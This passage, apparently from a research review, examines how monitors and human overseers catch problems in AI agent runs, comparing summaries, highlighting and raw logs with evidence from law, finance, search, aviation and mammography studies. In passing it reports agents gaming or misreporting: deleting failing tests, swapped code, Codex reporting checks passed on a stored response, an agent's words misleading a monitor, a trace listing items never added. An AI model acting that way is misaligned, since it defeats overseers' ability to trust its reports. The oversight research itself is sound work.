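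Evidence can also be hard to find even when it is in view. Sun and colleagues gave the three monitors the raw records of the real sessions and checked whether they cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence. The monitors did so in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. The evidence was present in both groups, but the longer records surrounded it with more material. The researchers acknowledge that some apparent failures of judgement may therefore be due to how the evidence was presented.

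### Summaries linked to their evidence

Sun and colleagues also built a tool that organises the log of an agent's session before a monitor reads it. The tool groups log entries by what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it replied, and then groups these activities by task. Every entry keeps its original text and its place in the log. The tool builds these groups by fixed rules, without using a language model to interpret the log.

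All eight monitors located swapped code more accurately with the tool, gaining 0.05 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores for explaining what the swap had changed rose by less than 0.05. The tool therefore helped monitors find evidence more than it helped them understand it, which fits the finding that most of the remaining failures were errors of judgement.

The researchers also checked for false alarms by adding cases in which the user had nothing to verify. On real sessions, the tool raised GLM-5.3's detection rate from 46% to 54% and cut its false alarm rate from 36% to 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna detected 94% of the cases that needed attention but also raised an alarm in 84% of those that didn't, so a person who relied on it would have to check nearly everything.

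Finally, Sun and colleagues added the tool to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on documented problems. In one task, Codex had to confirm that a program could contact an outside service. All four checks passed, but only because the program had reused a stored response. Without the tool, Codex reported that the checks had passed. With it, Codex noticed that the program had made no live request and told the user that the connection was unverified. In another task, Codex discovered that some of a model's test data had leaked into its training data, and withdrew a claimed improvement.

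In all five tasks, Codex disclosed the main problem more clearly or earlier when it used the tool. But the researchers ran each task only once with the tool and once without it. Their set-up also prompted Codex to review its work at certain points and gave it a checklist, and these reminders alone might have led it to look again.

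## Do people decide better from an AI summary or from the raw material?

An omission from a summary matters if it leads someone to decide worse than they would have from the original. Studies of how people use AI summaries have had conflicting results. Summaries improved forecasts of company earnings, made no difference to law students' accuracy, and left people searching online worse off when the AI was wrong. Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict.

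### Law students who could check the original

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of AI help on 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit, and answered multiple-choice questions about details, such as which state a company's address for service was in. They also rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. The researchers randomly assigned students to read the complaints alone, with a one-sentence AI summary, with AI highlighting, or with both. The highlighting shaded each word according to how much it had influenced the summary.

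Students with only the highlighting finished in just under 16 minutes on average, about 30% less time than students without AI, who took 22 minutes. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both seemed slower than those with only the highlighting, but the evidence was weak. Average accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups. The data rule out a gap of more than about seven percentage points between the best and worst groups, but the study could have missed a smaller one.

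The summaries could hardly have changed the students' answers. One of the three summaries stated only that the defendant had used false information to try to collect a debt, and gave no one's address. Students had to look for the answers in the complaint, which stayed on the screen. They could tell when they had found the right passage, and they had no time limit, so they could keep looking until they did. Students with a summary were as likely as the others to scroll to the end, and the summary didn't change their ratings of the plaintiff's case.

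An overseer with a specific question, an open log and plenty of time is in much the same position. But the experiment didn't test the effect of misleading summaries, because the researchers used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish. Of the 100 complaints they considered, 58 met that standard. The system also dates from 2022 or earlier, and two of the four authors worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied it, though a contract guaranteed their academic freedom.

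Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study of the same tool, in which two specialist employees reviewed its summaries for correctness and style. Highlighting the words that had most influenced a summary cut the time per document from 148 seconds to 83, but highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time. Two people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and nobody scored the quality of their reviews. Still, checking a summary against its source is closer to an overseer's work than answering questions about a lawsuit.

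### Summaries that felt helpful

People may like a summary whether or not it improves their decisions. The 30 participants in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* spent ten minutes looking for papers and data with an AI summary and ten minutes without one. On average, they rated their workload at 24 out of 100 with the summary and 29 without it, and their confidence in choosing results at 5.4 out of 7 with it and 5.1 without. Satisfaction and perceived usefulness were also higher with the summary, but all four differences could easily be due to chance. Half the participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without, and seven had no preference.

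Before the experiment, the researchers checked the model's summaries of ten other searches against the search results. Five were fully correct, four were partly correct and one was wrong. Two of the faulty summaries left out at least one of the five results they were supposed to cover. The researchers didn't measure whether participants chose better papers with a summary, so the experiment mostly shows how participants felt about the search.

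### Investors and earnings calls

Some of the best evidence for summaries comes from a task with a right answer, forecasting a company's earnings for the following year. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes research covering 200 companies, in which people made these forecasts from earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors. Sophisticated participants forecast 18% more accurately, and unsophisticated ones 7% more accurately, with AI summaries matched to their financial sophistication than with raw transcripts.

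One likely reason is that the gist of an earnings call is mostly the same as the facts a forecaster needs. Managers spend much of the call on sales, costs and their expectations for the year ahead, so a general summary will probably include them. In the refund example, by contrast, the fact that mattered was one edit among 900 steps.

Summaries can also influence what people ask. In a field experiment, *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) gave investors an AI summary of a company's annual report during a virtual conference call. Companies with a summary received 46% more questions than companies without one, and a larger share of the questions came from less experienced investors. The questions also kept closer to the topics in the summary. An AI summary of an agent's run might likewise help a newcomer join a review, but the newcomer would probably ask about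 the parts of the run the summary mentioned.

### When the AI is wrong or takes a side

*AI Overviews in Academic Search* describes work by Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), who found that people completed search tasks faster and had a better experience with a tool built on a language model. But their accuracy fell significantly on deliberately difficult questions where the model gave wrong facts, and they often didn't verify its answers. Kaiser and colleagues (2025) found that people using chatbots completed search tasks faster and could succeed more often, though they visited fewer primary sources. These results are compatible because relying on an unchecked answer saves time and does no harm when the answer is right.

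A summary can also change people's views through what it emphasises. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had a summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that stressed either benefits or harms. The researchers registered their two main hypotheses in advance.

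The table shows how much each kind of summary changed people's views compared with no summary. The figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive figure means a more favourable view.

| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 (may be chance) | −0.21 |
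| Support for related policies | 0.04 (may be chance) | −0.23 |

These effects are small. About 57% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had seen a summary stressing benefits would have a more favourable attitude than one who had seen no summary, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. For two people who had seen opposite summaries, the figure would be about 64%. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but position made no clear difference to intentions or policy support.

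The experiment shows that a curator could influence an overseer without stating anything false, although it doesn't show that anyone decided worse, because these questions had no agreed right answer. For example, "deleted two failing tests" makes the refund run sound much worse than "tidied the test suite". The law students' ratings didn't shift in this way, perhaps because their summaries were neutral and they had just spent several minutes answering questions about the document itself.

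### Summaries of what people have already read

In the main experiment of *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026), 54 people chose between two options in made-up scenarios. Each option had 25 facts, which appeared one at a time. Participants lost three points for each fact they saw and earned 50 for choosing the better option. Some had an AI assistant that summarised the notes they had taken so far. It gave either the gist (the main differences between the options) or a verbatim version that kept the details. After each summary, it asked about their priorities or what they still needed to know.

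People with the assistant chose the better option more often, especially when important facts appeared in random order. This is encouraging for oversight, since the important steps of an agent's run don't come first either. In the random order, the gist version improved accuracy more than the verbatim one. Which version people had made little difference to when they stopped. 44% of the gist group and 42% of the verbatim group stopped within the range the researchers had calculated was best.

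People with the assistant also looked at an estimated nine more facts. Google's AI Overviews, by contrast, reduced the number of sources people opened. A plausible explanation is that an AI Overview offers an answer before the person has read anything, while the assistant helped people see what they had already learned and what was missing. But the question after each summary could have caused the extra searching by itself, and the experiment had no group that received summaries without the question.

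All participants had read the original facts, so the assistant couldn't hide any from them, and the study didn't compare summaries with raw material. A review tool could work similarly. The overseer would read part of a log and take notes, and the tool would then summarise the notes and prompt the overseer to identify what remains unexplained. This would take much longer than reading a ready-made summary, so it would suit serious cases better than a queue of a thousand logs.

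### More evidence, worse forecasts

Showing people more can fix an omission, but it can also make their decisions worse. In December 2023, the financial data service FactSet added a generative AI tool called Mercury, at no extra cost to existing subscribers. It answered questions in plain language, drew charts and helped analysts find material in FactSet's databases. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) treated the launch as a natural experiment. They analysed 46,853 report-company pairs from reports written by 413 teams of analysts between January 2022 and October 2024.

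The researchers compared how reports changed after the launch, depending on whether they cited FactSet:

effect = (change in reports that cited FactSet) − (change in other reports).

Anything that affected all the reports equally, such as a turbulent quarter, cancels out. The full analysis also accounted for differences between analysts, brokerages and companies.

Reports that cited FactSet gained 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods of analysis, and analysts published them sooner after earnings announcements. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate than those of other analysts covering the same company. The measure was

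relative accuracy = (median error of all the analysts − this analyst's error) / standard deviation of the analysts' errors,

and it fell by 0.157. In an earlier abstract, Xue and colleagues put the rise in forecast errors at 59%. The September 2026 revision drops that figure and reports the fall in relative accuracy, a much less dramatic result.

Forecast accuracy fell mainly among analysts who followed more companies, worked in smaller teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day, and it fell little or not at all among the others. The reports also contained a more conflicting mix of positive and negative signs about earnings, and reports with more conflict tended to have less accurate forecasts. Xue and colleagues conclude that the tool gave the busiest analysts more material than they had the attention to check and combine.

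They also tested whether the information itself had become worse. A separate AI model had turned each report into a list of positive and negative signs, and these signs predicted later earnings as accurately as they had before the launch. A machine-learning model that used the signs, along with company accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts, also lost no accuracy after the launch. This supports the explanation based on limited attention, but the comparison favours the machine-learning model because it was given the signs and never had to read the reports or check their sources.

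The study has other limits. The researchers knew which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts had used Mercury. Analysts chose which service to use, and the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about a quarter to about a half. But reports that cited competing services showed no similar change, so a general trend among data providers is an unlikely explanation.

Other studies have found that AI makes analysts more accurate. *AI-powered Analysts* reports that brokerages that had integrated AI more fully made better forecasts, partly because AI reduced the effects of fatigue and excessive optimism. Xue and colleagues also cite Bertomeu and colleagues (2025), who concluded from Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT that access to AI made analysts more accurate. Xue and colleagues suggest that a tool frees an analyst's attention if it takes over routine work, but uses it up if it mainly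 supplies more material.

If a company lengthens its summaries after missing an incident because of a short one, it would also need to give reviewers more time or fewer cases. Reviewers who still have four minutes per case may give too little attention to the fact that the shorter summary left out.

### The deciding fact

A summary is most useful when it contains the fact that the right decision depends on. If that fact is missing, the harm depends on whether the reader can tell. A law student who can't find an address in the summary knows to keep looking, but someone who gets a wrong answer to a search has no obvious reason to continue. The middle columns of the table are judgements based on how each task worked, because the studies didn't measure what those columns describe directly.

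| Task | Deciding fact in the summary? | Could readers tell if it was missing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about legal complaints (Nielsen and colleagues) | Rarely | Yes | No clear change in accuracy |
| Earnings forecasts from calls (LeCompte) | Probably, in most cases | Not easily | 7–18% more accurate |
| Search tasks where the AI gave wrong facts (Spatharioti and colleagues) | No | Often not | Less accurate |

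The way an overseer words a question can determine whether they notice that a summary has left something out. If they want to know whether an agent contacted an outside server and the summary never mentions servers, they still have a reason to check the log. If they ask only whether anything went wrong, a summary that mentions no problems seems to answer the question. A list of specific questions would therefore make omissions easier to notice, but only for the kinds of problem that someone thought to include.

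### How good does a summary have to be?

An invented example shows how the answer depends on time. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agent runs contain a problem. Reviewers who read a full log spot the problem 80% of the time. If they read a summary that mentions it, they spot it 95% of the time. If the summary doesn't mention it, they still find it 20% of the time, because they sometimes open the log anyway. If the summaries mention a share m of the problems, the reviewers catch a share

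0.95m + 0.20(1 − m).

Reviewers would catch more problems from the summaries than from the full logs only if the summaries mentioned more than 80% of the problems (m > 0.8). If the summaries mentioned six of the ten problems, reviewers would catch 6.5 on average, compared with 8 from the full logs. Yet 99.6% of those summaries would have no serious omission, provided they left out nothing else important.

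The reviewers would catch 8 problems only if they had time to read every log. If they could read only a fifth of the logs, chosen at random, they would catch 1.6 problems on average, compared with 6.5 from summaries. In this example, the full logs are better only if the reviewers can read more than about 81% of them. People at Anthropic read a far smaller share than that, so summaries almost certainly help them find more problems.

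A summary helps less once a reviewer has picked out a case and has an hour to spend on it, because they can then read much of the log themselves. The summary saves them less time, and its omissions matter more. A summary that works well for choosing cases can therefore be a poor basis for closing one.

### What expertise adds

The evidence on how expertise changes the effect of summaries is mixed. Sophisticated investors gained more from summaries than unsophisticated investors did, but *AI-powered Analysts* found larger benefits for analysts with less experience of the company. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, summaries stressing benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue. Familiarity with the issue made no clear difference to how much summaries stressing harms changed people's attitudes.

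These results may differ because expertise helps in more than one way. An expert may make better use of a fact in the summary, which would explain the investors' results. An expert may also need the summary less, because they already know much of what it contains. An overseer probably benefits most from knowing what a complete account should include. Someone who knows the refund software would expect a summary of work on it to cover whether the calculation had changed, and could notice that this one didn't. None of these studies tested whether experts are better at noticing such gaps.

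### How far the results apply to overseers

The law students received specific questions, while an overseer often has to notice a problem that nobody has asked about. Law exams include a similar task called issue spotting, in which students work out which legal problems a set of facts raises. Nielsen and colleagues cite a small study by Choi and Schwarcz (2024) in which language models helped students more with simple multiple-choice questions than with complex issue-spotting ones. The comparison is loose because those students had a general AI assistant rather than a summary. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the benefits seen on factual questions will carry over to oversight.

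The students also had far less to read than someone overseeing a long agent run. Without AI, they took about 22 minutes to read three legal complaints and answer the questions on them, so reading everything was realistic. A long agent run can take weeks to read, which gives a summariser far more opportunities to leave out the decisive fact.

Earnings calls are more like agent runs in that even the raw transcript is partly an interested party's account of itself, since managers want their company to look good. An agent's reasoning and closing message have the same weakness. But forecasters eventually get feedback that overseers usually lack.

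Of the people studied, the FactSet analysts had working conditions most like those of overseers. They are professionals who follow many companies, handle a steady flow of material and work to deadlines. The harm was concentrated among those with the heaviest workloads. However, they were forecasting earnings, which requires weighing many signs together. An overseer can sometimes settle a case with a single log entry, and extra material would then be more useful if it included that entry and the tool made it easy to find.

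The consumer experiments resemble oversight least, because people looking up a health topic in a mock search usually have little at stake and no duty to check the sources. An overseer should be harder to influence, but may read hundreds of summaries from the same curator, so even a small, consistent bias could affect many decisions.

Researchers could test this directly by planting known problems in real agent logs, leaving them out of some of the summaries, and randomly assigning overseers to read the log, a summary or both. They could then measure how many problems the overseers caught, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took. *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Cho and colleagues that measures how well business students remember news articles with and without an AI summary. The study also compares trading after 1,734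 Wall Street Journal articles, about a third of which had a summary. An oversight test would need to measure what people do, as the trading data do, because an overseer can remember a summary perfectly and still approve a run that should have been stopped.

The test could also separate the summary's influence from the log's. *First Impressions* (2026) does this for shopping by showing people product descriptions, customer reviews and AI summaries of the reviews in stages, including cases where the reviews and the summary conflict. Overseers could similarly record one verdict after reading the summary and another after reading the log. If they cleared a run at first and then changed their minds, the researchers would know that they would have missed the problem with the summary alone.

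## Do people overlook what the AI has not marked?

Marking leaves the whole record visible, but readers may look mainly where the marks are. Highlighting did not clearly harm the law students' work, though they had specific questions to answer. Psychologists first measured this risk in simulated cockpits. The best measurements now come from breast cancer screening, where early marking software helped little but a recent AI system has helped radiologists find more cancers.

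### Omission and commission

Automation bias means using an aid's output in place of one's own search and checking, and it can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it, as when a reviewer overlooks the swapped refund figures because the curator marked only the deleted tests. In a commission error, a person acts on a false report without checking it, or despite evidence against it, for example by shutting down a harmless agent because of a false flag.

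In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people miss events that a computer aid fails to announce and whether they follow its false instructions. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task, in which they followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events. Of 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

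*Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reported that students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its false instructions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the average scores. The table's figure of 6.0 for students without the aid was calculated from the other figures.

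| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 not announced | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a false instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid therefore caused new errors but still improved the total. Leaving false instructions aside, each correct announcement added about 0.13 correct responses, and each missing one reduced them by about 0.38. At those rates, an aid has to announce about three-quarters of events before it does more good than harm. This estimate assumes that people would treat a less reliable aid the same way. It also gives every event equal weight, although a tool that marked twenty trivial problems and left out one serious one would serve an overseer badly.

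Excessive trust doesn't fully explain the omissions, because the students underestimated the aid. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 other students. Neither working with a partner nor seeing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a clear difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't reduce omission errors. In those cases, as when a summary leaves something out, people have nothing to check.

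Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today describes a flight simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they said afterwards that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports that people comparing faces did much worse when an AI system gave them wrong advice, though they had nothing at stake.

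### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a medical image that may contain an abnormality. The marks are meant to draw attention to things a reader might overlook, and the reader decides what they are. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested what happens when the software fails. Twenty trained readers saw 60 mammograms (breast X-rays) with the software's marks, and another 19 saw the same mammograms without them. Thirty of the mammograms were of women with cancer. The table shows how often each group decided to call a woman with cancer back for more tests.

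| Cancers in the set | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 with no marks at all | 21% | 46% |

Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the X-ray. When the researchers excluded six of them, the figures for unmarked cancers rose to 33% with the software and 54% without it.

The comparison wasn't randomised, because the researchers recruited the second group only after the first had done surprisingly badly. Readers with the software called back fewer women with cancer and fewer healthy women, so they may just have been more reluctant to call anyone back. But the gap between the groups was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only nine for correctly marked ones, which suggests that the missing marks also mattered.

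The readers with the software had used it before in a trial where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two cancers with no marks. The new set contained nine such cancers. Of the ten readers who later answered questions about it, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. Similarly, if an AI filter starts missing more after an update, its overseer might notice only that it flags less.

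In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue that complacency is too simple an explanation. The software placed about two marks on every case, so readers could reasonably learn that a case without marks was probably healthy. They might then search it less thoroughly, or search it fully but dismiss something suspicious as harmless because the software hadn't marked it. Telling readers to look harder would not prevent the second mistake. False marks also take time to dismiss, which leaves less time for the rest of the image.

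### Marking software in clinics and laboratories

A 2007 study by Fenton, Taplin, Carney and colleagues examined CAD in ordinary use. It covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002, when seven of the facilities adopted the software. Detection barely changed, from 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adoption to 4.20 after. Facilities using the software called back 32% more women and performed biopsies on 20% more, according to NIH's summary, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007).

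The study also measured the chance that radiologists would rate a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. This was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. The facilities chose whether to adopt CAD, so other differences between them could have contributed to this gap. The results still give no sign that the marks were worth the extra tests.

Laboratory experiments suggest why marks might help people find some cancers without changing the total found. Ridley, in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, describes a 2012 eye-tracking study in which people searched images less completely when they had marks. They found more of the marked targets and fewer of the unmarked ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, found that marks harmed detection of unmarked targets more when targets were rare, but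 that marks people had to request did not cause this harm.

Showing marks only on request has a drawback, though, because people often don't ask for them. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained students to look for cancer in mammograms, one in ten of which showed it. When the marks appeared automatically, the students missed 26% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 30% of the healthy images. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they asked for them only 34% of the time. They then missed 32% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 17% of the healthy images.

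In a second experiment, the students gave their own answer first and then always saw the marks. They missed fewer cancers than with automatic marks and raised no more false alarms. This supports forming a view before seeing the AI's, but Kunar also cites work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched less of an image if they knew that marks would follow. Overseers asked for their verdict first might therefore review less carefully if they know they will see the AI's afterward.

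### A trial in which AI helped

The strongest evidence that curation can help people find more comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

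The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The detection figures below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, and the rest come from Gommers and colleagues.

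| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. If reading is measured as the number of radiologists per examination, this means about one examination in eight got a second reader.

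Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI support didn't make them much more common. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The data are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than 18%.

Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and the trial could calculate it because misses eventually came to light:

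sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers) = 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly clears. It didn't fall, so the screening didn't find the extra cancers by calling back many more healthy women.

The size of the benefit to patients is less certain. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers detected per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without AI, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel is more optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

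### What had changed since the early software

Most of the older software's marks were false, since it placed about two on each case while only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer. Modern risk scores are much better at separating the cases with cancer from the rest. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version used in MASAI and a newer one on a separate group of women. The MASAI version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%.

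But the newer version was no better at identifying the cancers that screening had missed. It gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Some of those tumours may not have been visible at the time. But a developer who tested the update only on cancers that radiologists had found would have overestimated the improvement. A company that tests a new monitor only on incidents it already knows about could make the same mistake.

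The early software marked places on an image. In MASAI, AI risk scores also determined how many radiologists read each case, with two for the riskiest cases and one for the rest. A woman whose cancer received a misleadingly low score still had a radiologist look for it. The trial tested the scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Breast cancer also suits this kind of screening. A biopsy can usually show whether a suspicious area is cancer, which gives developers reliable examples to train and test on. Screening also has a defined target, and follow-up reveals many of the missed cases.

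### Why people miss rare things

Even without AI, people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 by asking people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. Kunar reports that participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

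People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop searching sooner. Eye-tracking shows that they more often give up before their eyes have reached the target. They also demand more evidence before reporting one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to wandering attention.

The evidence from clinics is mixed on whether readers are more likely to miss abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a clinic's normal work over six months. Readers missed 30% of them, and did better when cancers were common. But a study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made little difference to how well readers detected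 abnormalities in chest images. Overseers read transcripts rather than images, so the exact percentages may not apply to them.

A filter can counteract the effect by making problems more common in what people read. In the invented example of 100,000 transcripts, the filter passed on 1,000 that included 80 of the 100 problems, which raised the prevalence from 0.1% to 8%. Suppose reviewers read transcripts in full and miss problems at about the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured. At 8% prevalence, they would miss about 16% of the 80 problems and find about 67. Without the filter, they would miss at least 30% of the 100 and find at most 70, after reading a hundred times as much. If the filter flagged 90 problems instead of 80, reviewers would find about 76, more than they would find by reading everything.

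Working with frequent targets may also make people more willing to report one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

The higher prevalence in the queue doesn't help reviewers find the 20 problems that the filter didn't flag. Those problems are now harder to find, because they are scattered among 99,000 transcripts, or about one in 5,000, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering. Anyone who reads those transcripts will find almost nothing for weeks, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that they are likely to overlook a problem when one appears. Sampling the unflagged transcripts can still help to estimate what the filter missed, but the people doing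 it need to know that a long run of harmless transcripts is normal.

### Screening an AI system's behaviour

Some kinds of AI behaviour are about as easy to define as a tumour. Dubois and colleagues tested a scanner for refusals that was almost perfect by their definition, and a database can show whether an agent issued a refund. For problems like these, a company can measure a filter's accuracy and improve it. "Anything that suggests the model is pursuing its own aims" is much harder to label, and when experts disagree about a transcript, there is no test like a biopsy to show who is right.

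Missed misbehaviour is also less likely to be discovered than missed cancer. A tumour that screening misses usually grows until someone notices it. If an agent deletes a test, the deletion may cause a visible failure a month later, or never. Outsiders can sometimes report harm, but Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents went unnoticed for months even though they affected real organisations. Without dependable follow-up, a company can't calculate the sensitivity of its whole review process the way the Swedish researchers did.

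A tumour can't mislead the software that scores the X-ray, whereas an agent's own words can mislead a monitor, as Claude's did at Anthropic.

Companies could most directly copy MASAI's practice of sending extra reviewers to the riskiest cases, but they would still lack its other safeguard, a human reader for every low-scoring case. Anthropic's agents produce 50 million or more transcripts every week, and reading each one once, at twenty minutes per transcript, would take over 400,000 full-time staff. A company could have people read every transcript only for a small group of runs chosen in advance, such as those in which an agent had permission to change the monitoring software.

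## What do people miss when they check an AI agent's work?

People who check an AI agent's finished work usually notice when the result looks incomplete or the method looks odd. They often miss a wrong assumption, a skipped step or a case that nobody tested. The experiments behind these findings are small, but they come closer to real oversight than the studies of law students, searchers and radiologists, because participants had to decide whether to accept an agent's work.

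### A guessed ticket price

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses websites, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's trace lists its plan, its actions and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots of the pages it visited.

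In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two young children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

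A total based on a guessed price looks just like one based on real prices, so participants saw nothing in the final answer to make them look further. Several focused on that answer, or checked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. The agent's trace could also mislead them. In one food order, it listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, though the agent had added only two.

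People noticed some errors and let them pass. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six recipes they had asked for and thought that was probably good enough. These choices are reasonable when little is at stake, so people may let fewer errors pass in a job where errors matter. The researchers also chose tasks that the agent sometimes got wrong, so ten wrong answers out of 12 is not its normal error rate.

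### Steps, sources or requirements

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary justified the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged whether finished answers were correct.

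| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, and only two tasks per kind had wrong answers, so the errors in the specification tasks may have been easier to spot. People spent longest on the specification and went back to the full trace more often with it (eight times, against four for the flowchart and two for the citations), so it may have helped partly by making them work harder.

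### Why a sensible process reassured people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

The trouble is that most wrong answers also come from sensible-looking steps. To compare aquarium prices, an agent should open the website, find the ticket prices, multiply them and subtract the cost of the passes. A flowchart of the run with the guessed price could show all of these steps. Suppose that 95% of correct runs and 90% of wrong ones look sensible at this level. A reviewer who thinks an answer has an even chance of being right, and then sees sensible steps, should raise that chance only to

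0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%.

A screenshot of the real youth price would be much better evidence. If 90% of correct runs and 10% of wrong ones contained such a screenshot, seeing it would raise the chance that the run was correct from 50% to 90%.

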